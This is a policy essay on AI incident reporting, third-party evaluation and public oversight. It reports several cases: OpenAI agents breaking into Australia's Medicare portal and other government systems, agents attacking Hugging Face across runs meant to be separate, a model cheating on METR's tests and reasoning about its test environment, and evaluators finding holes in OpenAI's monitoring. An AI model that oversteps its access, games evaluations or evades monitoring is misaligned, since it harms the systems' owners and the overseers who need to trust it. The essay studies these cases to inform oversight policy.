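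The definition can also miss strange behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been nearly dormant for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web notes that the episode fits none of the EU code's categories cleanly. Outsiders could investigate because the agents had posted on a public website, and the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. They would have had no such record if the agents had exchanged the same messages on OpenAI's own servers.

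New York also lets members of the public report an incident. They can submit the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and California asks for the same details, as Counsel Stack sets out. New York's office must review every report from a developer, but it only "may" review one from the public. Someone outside the company would also struggle to explain why an event meets the definition, especially the part about deceiving the developer.

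The office could improve on some of this. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". For example, the regulator might ask developers to publish a short notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, even if no one was hurt.

### The Medicare portal

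A 2026 case in Australia shows how slowly information can reach the public when a developer decides for itself whom to tell and when. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

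Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed. Dates in the table are in Australian time. About 83 days passed between the breach and the notification. Accounts that date the breach to 18 June and the notification to 10 September give 84 days because they mix American and Australian dates.

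| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
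| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The public announcement came 97 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. Officials then had the information for 14 days before the public did, though their cybersecurity team did not read it for the first day and a half.

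OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed earlier training and testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing something it could probably have kept quiet, but Australia depended entirely on the company to look for the problem and report it.

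Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He told the hearing it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI also sent its notice to an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said people had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. But OpenAI had more senior contacts. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice, though Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* does not suggest that Altman knew of the breach at the time.

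The Australian government wasn't in a hurry to tell the public either. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to check for further damage, and his team was still reviewing logs. But if OpenAI had agreed, the company would have had an official reason to stay silent.

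### What each deadline would have required

The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered a report under New York's law, even if the law had been in force. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got past a government agency's controls, but the law covers models that deceive their own developer. California's similar definition would be just as hard to meet.

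The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a closer fit, but the AI Act mainly concerns models that a company puts on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release this one. In all three places, the report would also have gone to an American or European authority, which would have had to decide whether to warn Australia.

The table below shows how quickly OpenAI would have had to act if the breach had qualified. It counts from 12 August, the date by which the tabled documents show OpenAI had recorded the incident. This favours OpenAI, which may have recorded it earlier.

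| Rule | Deadline | Report due | How long before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, as advisers to the governor propose | 48 hours | 14 August | 27 days |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 days |
| California, current law | 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

Any of these deadlines would have brought the news forward by at least two weeks, but none would have shortened the first 54 days, because they run only from when the developer learns of an incident. New York's is the hardest to evade, because a developer with enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred can't postpone its report by putting off a formal conclusion. The developer can correct the report later. Under that rule, wanting to understand more of the facts would not have excused Kwon's company for waiting.

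A reporting deadline may never begin to run for a developer that doesn't look for incidents, and looking can be expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. Information Age reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A deadline without a duty to monitor could therefore favour a developer that searches less thoroughly than OpenAI did. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors training in real time, and KBC reports that it alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That improvement came more from detection than from any deadline, since Australia had none.

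### OpenAI's own timetable

On 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents and a new process for reporting such events. It said it did so because decisions about AI should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it was internal and voluntary.

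Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected incident, and staff then assign it to one of three tracks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* says the company will take up to six business days to publish incidents that are ready for disclosure, and up to twelve for those that need a minor investigation. More complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer.

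This puts the loosest timetable on the incidents most likely to affect outsiders. OpenAI may tell the public within days if a model hides its mistakes from its developers, but publication could take months if the model breaks into someone else's server. The server's owner needs time to fix it and may not want OpenAI to describe the flaw. Those are good reasons to delay publication, but they don't explain a delay in telling the owner. Kwon said at the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood what had happened.

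### What came out later

The first accounts of the Medicare breach were incomplete. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breaches and its response to them. The statement, which IT-Online reproduces at length, says the model had retrieved credentials.

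The account of what happened at other agencies also changed. When the government announced the breach, Marles said interactions with three other websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible. It also said a crime statistics tool in New South Wales had returned operational logs. It reported no evidence that its agents had seen anyone's medical records.

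These corrections don't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, because first reports often contain mistakes. But they weaken the argument for waiting until the facts are complete, since OpenAI waited at least four weeks and still got an important detail wrong. An earlier notice that listed what was still uncertain would have been more useful than the one OpenAI published, which sounded settled.

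On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned into the incident. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, it plans to create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report such incidents, with a bill due in 2027. The same article says OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion. The government's plan goes further than the review's recommendation, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes as asking the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Head Topics reports that the deadline is still unclear, but that companies which report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

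Neither the planned regulator nor a deadline would necessarily help the public find out what happened. The government has published the recommendations but not the full review behind them. Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The public learned about the missed email and the delays inside government only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence.

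### Reasons to withhold information

Some reasons for secrecy are strong. OpenAI's email described a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password. The portal stayed online for more than five days after the email arrived, so if OpenAI had published the description at once, anyone could have tried to repeat the attack. Detailed test results showing how a model helped someone plan a biological attack might also help an attacker.

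Privacy is another concern, because an agent's logs may contain personal information from the systems it entered. Companies also have trade secrets, such as training methods that cost a lot to develop and that a competitor could copy. Claims of trade secrecy deserve more suspicion, because a developer can describe almost any embarrassing detail of how it trains models as commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is.

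These reasons usually apply to particular details for a limited time. Once the Medicare portal went offline on 15 September, a short public statement would have carried much less risk, although other government sites might have had similar weaknesses. Australians waited another nine days for one. Even before the portal went offline, a statement that an agent had broken into it, without explaining how, would have helped an attacker little.

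### Disclosure in tiers

A developer can give different people different amounts of information instead of publishing everything or nothing. The RAISE Act already does this to some extent. The public gets summaries, while the state office gets incident reports and internal risk assessments. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but where possible they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

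For the Medicare breach, a fuller set of tiers might have looked like this:

| Recipient | When | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | As soon as OpenAI suspected a break-in | The flaw, the commands the agent ran and the files it opened |
| Australian cybersecurity and AI safety authorities | Within 72 hours | The same details, plus the missing safeguards and any other sites the agent had visited |
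| The public | Once the portal was offline, or after two weeks at most | What happened, what data the agent reached, what remained uncertain and where to ask questions |
| Approved researchers | After a few months | The agent's logs, without personal data or working attack methods |

The third row sets a two-week limit because an agency could otherwise keep the public waiting by leaving a system unrepaired. The exact length matters less than having someone other than the developer or the agency embarrassed by the failure decide on any extension.

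Tiers have drawbacks, because each new recipient could leak information and authorities may receive more reports than they can handle. Services Australia took five days to confirm one vulnerability, and a small clinic or a volunteer-run website would have far fewer people to investigate. A developer should therefore send a notice that its recipient can act on, starting with what to switch off or repair.

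The bigger weakness is that the developer usually decides which details belong in which tier. It could label something a security risk when the main danger is to its reputation, and a reader who sees only the redacted version couldn't tell. New York's law partly guards against this by requiring developers to keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could compare the two versions and check whether the reasons given for each redaction were honest.

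## Checking claims about systems outsiders cannot see

Without a subpoena, outsiders usually have to trust a developer's account of what its redacted documents contain. Suppose two companies each announce that its new model will not break into other people's computers, and each reports 10,000 tests without a break-in. The first company is right, but the second company's model will break in about ten times a day once it handles a million tasks a day. Readers could not tell from the announcements which company is right, and the second company may sincerely believe its own claim.

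Verifying a claim means establishing that it is true without relying on the word of whoever makes it. Confidentiality is one obstacle, but others would remain even if a developer published everything it had.

### What weights and tests can show

An engineer can read the source code of an ordinary program and find the line that deletes a file. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read to find out whether the model would ever attack a hospital. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside models, and one interpretability company, Goodfire, will analyse OpenAI's models during training under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026. Goodfire's methods may reveal warning signs, but they are far from being able to certify a whole model.

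Evaluators therefore rely mostly on tests. They give a model tasks and watch what it does, which tells them about a sample of situations. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, the chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

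(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures a day at one million uses a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

The same formula gives the chance that a faulty model gets a perfect score:

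| True failure rate | Failures a day at one million uses | Chance of 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 37% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |

Ten thousand trials will almost certainly produce at least one failure in a model that fails once in a thousand uses, but will usually produce none in the second company's model, which fails once in 100,000. How much this matters depends on the failure, since few people would worry about ten rude replies a day, but ten break-ins a day would be very serious.

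### When tests do not resemble use

Even the limit of 3/*n* holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used. Suppose a model fails only in long conversations in Swahili, which make up 1% of its use, and fails in 2% of those. At a million uses a day, it fails 200 times a day. An English-language test would find none of these failures, however many trials it included, and the low limit from the formula would not apply to Swahili speakers.

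Repeating the same prompts causes a similar problem. If evaluators run 100 prompts 100 times each, and the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, they have closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000. The limit is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. People who want a model to misbehave will also search for prompts that work, so their requests won't resemble a random sample.

Evaluators may also have tested a different model from the one people use. A public product adds instructions, tools and filters to the underlying model, and the company can update any of them later. Someone testing the model online generally can't tell which version is answering. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that users have often discovered what a model can do only after its release, for example by connecting it to other software.

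Some models never reach the public. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that some of the most severe risks may arise much earlier, while a model's developer is using it internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testing the model alone reveals little about those procedures.

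A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anderljung and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests. Good test results would then be hard to interpret. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed the model reasoning about the test environment. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

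### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

That evaluation also shows that even experts can fail to agree on a number. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

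| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given, as the estimate is beyond the tests' reliable range |

The estimates range from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. More careful arithmetic wouldn't settle which one to use, because how cheating should be counted depends partly on the question. An employer who wants a task done properly would count it as failure, while someone worried about what the model could achieve by breaking rules might not.

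METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post. METR says the teams checked the post for confidential material and that their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

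### Confidential evidence

Better access doesn't necessarily let the public check more. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports the main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI was responsible for much of the speedup.

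According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

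Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious safety argument, since METR was already worried about acceleration. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a given redaction.

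The access did let METR catch problems that a reader of Anthropic's published documents could not. METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private one and said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

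An accurate claim can also rest on poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not agree that the report had shown this. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

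### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's staff had all the access that outsiders lack, but still took months to understand what their agents were doing before and during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up, say that engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not see its wider significance until an audit in July. By then, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations had been communicating across runs that were meant to stay separate, and had compromised parts of both companies' systems.

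Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its later account, OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had the relevant records all along, but no one there had connected the odd traffic in May with a larger pattern.

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, after the first signs but before the discovery. It said it was reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents and that the company had shared them. This was reasonable given the incidents METR knew about, but neither METR nor OpenAI could count the ones that nobody had yet recognised. METR also noted that a traditional evaluation before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because finding that out required deep access to internal systems.

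Outside reviewers were more useful after the attack. METR's *Featured Research* lists an independent investigation, dated 26 August, of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. Outsiders could not have worked out either point from Hugging Face's side alone. But an investigation of one known incident can't show how many others there were. By then OpenAI had recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which the public did not hear about for another month.

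Reviewers can also look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. METR's *Updates* reports in an October entry that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR reported in March, also found several. These results show that the monitoring had flaws, but not how many remain.

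Apollo argues that testing a finished model could never have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Reviewers would have needed to be inside the company at the time, and someone would have had to act on their warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that independent evaluators can look and warn but have no power to stop a developer.

### Who checks, and on what terms

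Anderljung and colleagues identify four decisions that a developer must partly give up for its reviewers to be independent: who does the checking and how they are paid, what questions they ask, what they can see, and what happens to the results. A developer that controls only access still has an effective veto, because reviewers can't find a fault without seeing the relevant records. The main forms of checking divide up these decisions differently.

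| Form of checking | Usual access | Who pays | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access | The public model, sometimes with extra tools | Universities and grants, sometimes with free credits from the developer | Strong, but the developer can withdraw any special access | Usually free, unless the terms of access restrict it |
| Paid audit | Whatever the contract or law allows | Usually the developer | Weak if the developer chooses and can replace the auditor | Often only with the developer's consent |
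| Government institute | Models before release, by agreement or law | Taxpayers | Strong against the company, weaker against the government | The institute decides, within limits such as national security |
| Embedded evaluator | Some internal models, records and staff | Varies, and some evaluators refuse payment | Mixed, because the developer chooses them | Varies, usually subject to redaction |
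| Protected whistleblower | Whatever their job shows them | The developer, as their employer | Depends on protection from dismissal | Mainly to authorities |

Researchers with ordinary access depend least on a developer, and there can be many of them. They are well placed to find out that a chatbot treats speakers of one language worse than speakers of another. But they can't examine an unreleased model or read internal logs, so they would struggle to check a claim about how often agents escape during training.

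Auditors can see more, but Anderljung and colleagues note that Enron's auditors failed to uncover its fraud. The causes they list include the auditors' lack of independence from management and formulaic auditing standards. Under similar standards for AI, an auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without checking whether the tests were any good. Anderljung and colleagues suggest thinking of reviewers more as scientists who look for unknown problems, and rewarding them for finding these.

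Public funding removes one source of pressure on evaluators, which is dependence on developers for money. Britain gave its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, £100 million so that neutral third parties would assess risks. A government institute may also see classified information about threats that a private evaluator can't. But its government might be a customer of the developer or want a domestic company to succeed, and people in other countries have no say over what the institute examines.

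Donations are another way for evaluators to avoid taking the developer's money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free computing credits. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Few organisations could raise that much, so donations may not fund the many evaluators a growing industry would need. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay evaluators and thinks they need a viable business model.

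### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester with continuing access to a developer's systems, similar to an employee's. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge within hours. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic called this an inaccurate description of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports.

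The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but leave fewer people able to compare developers. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

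In September, Anthropic said its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, though it was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, according to Reuters. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.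 METR is at the highest level, with access close to an employee's.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. The terms vary a good deal:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Limits on what they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but can't veto findings |
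| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

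The ban on discussing internal-only models leaves a large gap in what the public can learn. OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into the Medicare portal, so the public would not hear what Transluce had found about a model like it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly acknowledges all this and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will report which of its requests for further access OpenAI declined.

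METR has more freedom in its part of OpenAI's programme because it can set its own priorities, though only for the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful results). It will look for misaligned behaviour in that run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitoring may have missed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This improves on a general inspection because it commits the developer to something that could turn out to be false. One claim Apollo will test is that models have not covertly tried to work against their developer during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but a search that finds none could only make it more likely, just as 10,000 trials without a failure can't prove that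 the failure rate is zero.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and is glad the work is happening at all, but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

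They also get too little time. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model's release, and more as risks grow. But the developer might release several newer models during a six-month review.

Even generous access would leave the developer in charge of some important choices. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Audrey Tang, argues that evaluators engaged by the laboratories and using the laboratories' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company or government. Nor can they reassure the people who bear the risk. METR can report that a model stayed below Anthropic's threshold, but a hospital cannot tell from that finding whether the threshold was low enough.

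### Employees who speak up

Evaluators often need employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx says staff "help you find your blind spots". Under Apollo's agreement, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to more people. That helps if they already know whom to ask for, but an employee with unwelcome information may not want the company to know they have shared it.

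Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it could keep a true account out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo may still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, attributed their dismissals to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing what the employees shared and what the policies allowed.

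California's SB 53 protects AI company employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo. An employee who told an evaluator about a danger could therefore have weaker protection than one who told the attorney general, even if the evaluator was better able to understand the warning.

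### Audit laws

All of these evaluators depend on the developer's consent. The companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September promised to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. State legislators have tried several ways to make external checks less dependent on developers' consent.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for large frontier companies to undergo independent audits, so that they cannot simply decline to be examined. How much this achieves depends especially on who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can see internal models, and how much of the result the public can read. Auditors also need a standard to audit against. If they check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

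California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register could help exclude auditors with a record of lenient or dishonest work, but it would not give honest auditors access to the systems they audit. If the state assigned auditors, as the governor's advisers have suggested, it would be harder for a developer to find a friendly one.

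SB 813, another California bill from 2025, originally proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would give them a strong reason to let outsiders examine their models. But if several organisations competed for their business, each would be tempted to make certification easy. Someone harmed by a certified model might then find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had never tested the model in a situation like theirs.

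## What lay deliberation can and cannot judge about frontier AI

Few members of the public will see a developer's internal logs, and evaluators who do see them often can't determine how a model will behave. A citizen panel judging a model therefore depends on others for most of its facts, though this matters less for some parts of the decision than for others.

### Three conditions for deliberation

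Buhmann and Fieseler, in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* (2023), ask how AI companies could take part in public deliberation about systems that hardly anyone understands. They start with three conditions that deliberation should meet:

- **Participation:** people whom a decision might harm have equal access to the discussion.
- **Comprehension:** participants have all the information they need about the problem, the proposed solutions and the likely consequences.
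- **Multivocality:** participants can raise concerns and exchange arguments freely, and can change their minds when they hear a better argument.

AI makes these conditions hard to meet because it can be opaque for three reasons. Strategic opacity arises when a company hides something outsiders could otherwise understand, perhaps to protect users' privacy or avoid regulation. Expert opacity arises when specialists understand something but other people don't. Buhmann and Fieseler use "true opacity" for what even a system's developers find hard to explain or trace. A secret training method is strategically opaque, for example, while the reason a model broke into a website may be truly opaque. A company can reduce strategic opacity by publishing more, and teaching can reduce expert opacity, but neither helps when the developers don't understand something themselves.

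Comprehension suffers most directly, and publishing more can make it worse because the technical detail may overwhelm people. Participation suffers because AI systems keep changing, so people need lasting access, not just an invitation to one event. Multivocality is limited because experts dominate the discussion in public code repositories, even though anyone can look at them. Journalists can raise concerns that experts neglect, but usually only when a story is big enough to attract them.

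Experts' understanding is also limited, because they may know how a system works without knowing what people want from it or fear about it. Buhmann and Fieseler think experts can make up for this only by involving a wide range of citizens.

### Dividing the work between forums

Buhmann and Fieseler propose that different forums do different jobs and pass their results to each other, so that no single forum has to meet all three conditions.

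| Forum | Main job | Who takes part | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committees | Assess systems and propose technical tools and policies | People chosen for their competence | Active |
| AI mini-publics | Explain the experts' findings and connect them with public concerns | A sample of citizens | None, where possible |
| The wider public | Scrutinise the findings, raise new problems and resist harmful systems | Anyone | Passive |

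They use "mini-public" more loosely than most writers on deliberation. Their examples include think tanks and interest groups, and they suggest that bodies such as the Royal Society could host some of this work. A scientific academy might explain AI very well, but its members aren't representative of the population, so experts would be checking other experts.

Citizens would need some reason to accept the experts' conclusion, even if they did not follow the technical argument. Buhmann and Fieseler find one in what the political theorist Alfred Moore calls "deliberative acceptance". An expert committee votes, and the result stands only if the losing side confirms that it had ample opportunity to prevent the decision and that the others took its criticisms into account. Suppose nine of twelve specialists think a model is safe to release. A citizen has more reason to accept their view if the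 other three say they had a full hearing than if they resign in protest. The public must also be able to influence what the experts discuss and reject their conclusions.

Buhmann and Fieseler acknowledge that mini-publics may replace wider public debate instead of supporting it, and that companies may use dialogue to avoid changing their conduct. They still hope that the need to deal with opacity will eventually make companies more open. The talks over embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 gave this hope mixed support, since OpenAI and Anthropic admitted outsiders but kept the right to redact what those outsiders publish.

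### When the experts can't check either

Deliberative acceptance can show that experts argued fairly, but not that they had the evidence they needed. All twelve specialists might get a full hearing and still be wrong because none of them had seen the developer's logs.

Buhmann and Fieseler assume that members of an expert committee know equally much about AI and so can argue as equals, but their knowledge is unequal if one member works for the developer and the others have read only its published reports. Outside specialists who read METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, for example, would understand it better than a lay panel would, but they would be missing the same evidence.

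The division of labour still has some use when nobody can verify a claim. Experts can report that they don't know and explain why, as METR did when it could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and a mini-public can then discuss what a developer should do while the answer is unknown. But the mini-public should be wary of claims of ignorance. Buhmann and Fieseler warn that companies can use the impossibility of complete transparency as an excuse not to give ordinary explanations. OpenAI may not know exactly why its agent entered the Medicare portal, but it could still explain who approved the training run and what safeguards were in place.

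### Choosing between experts

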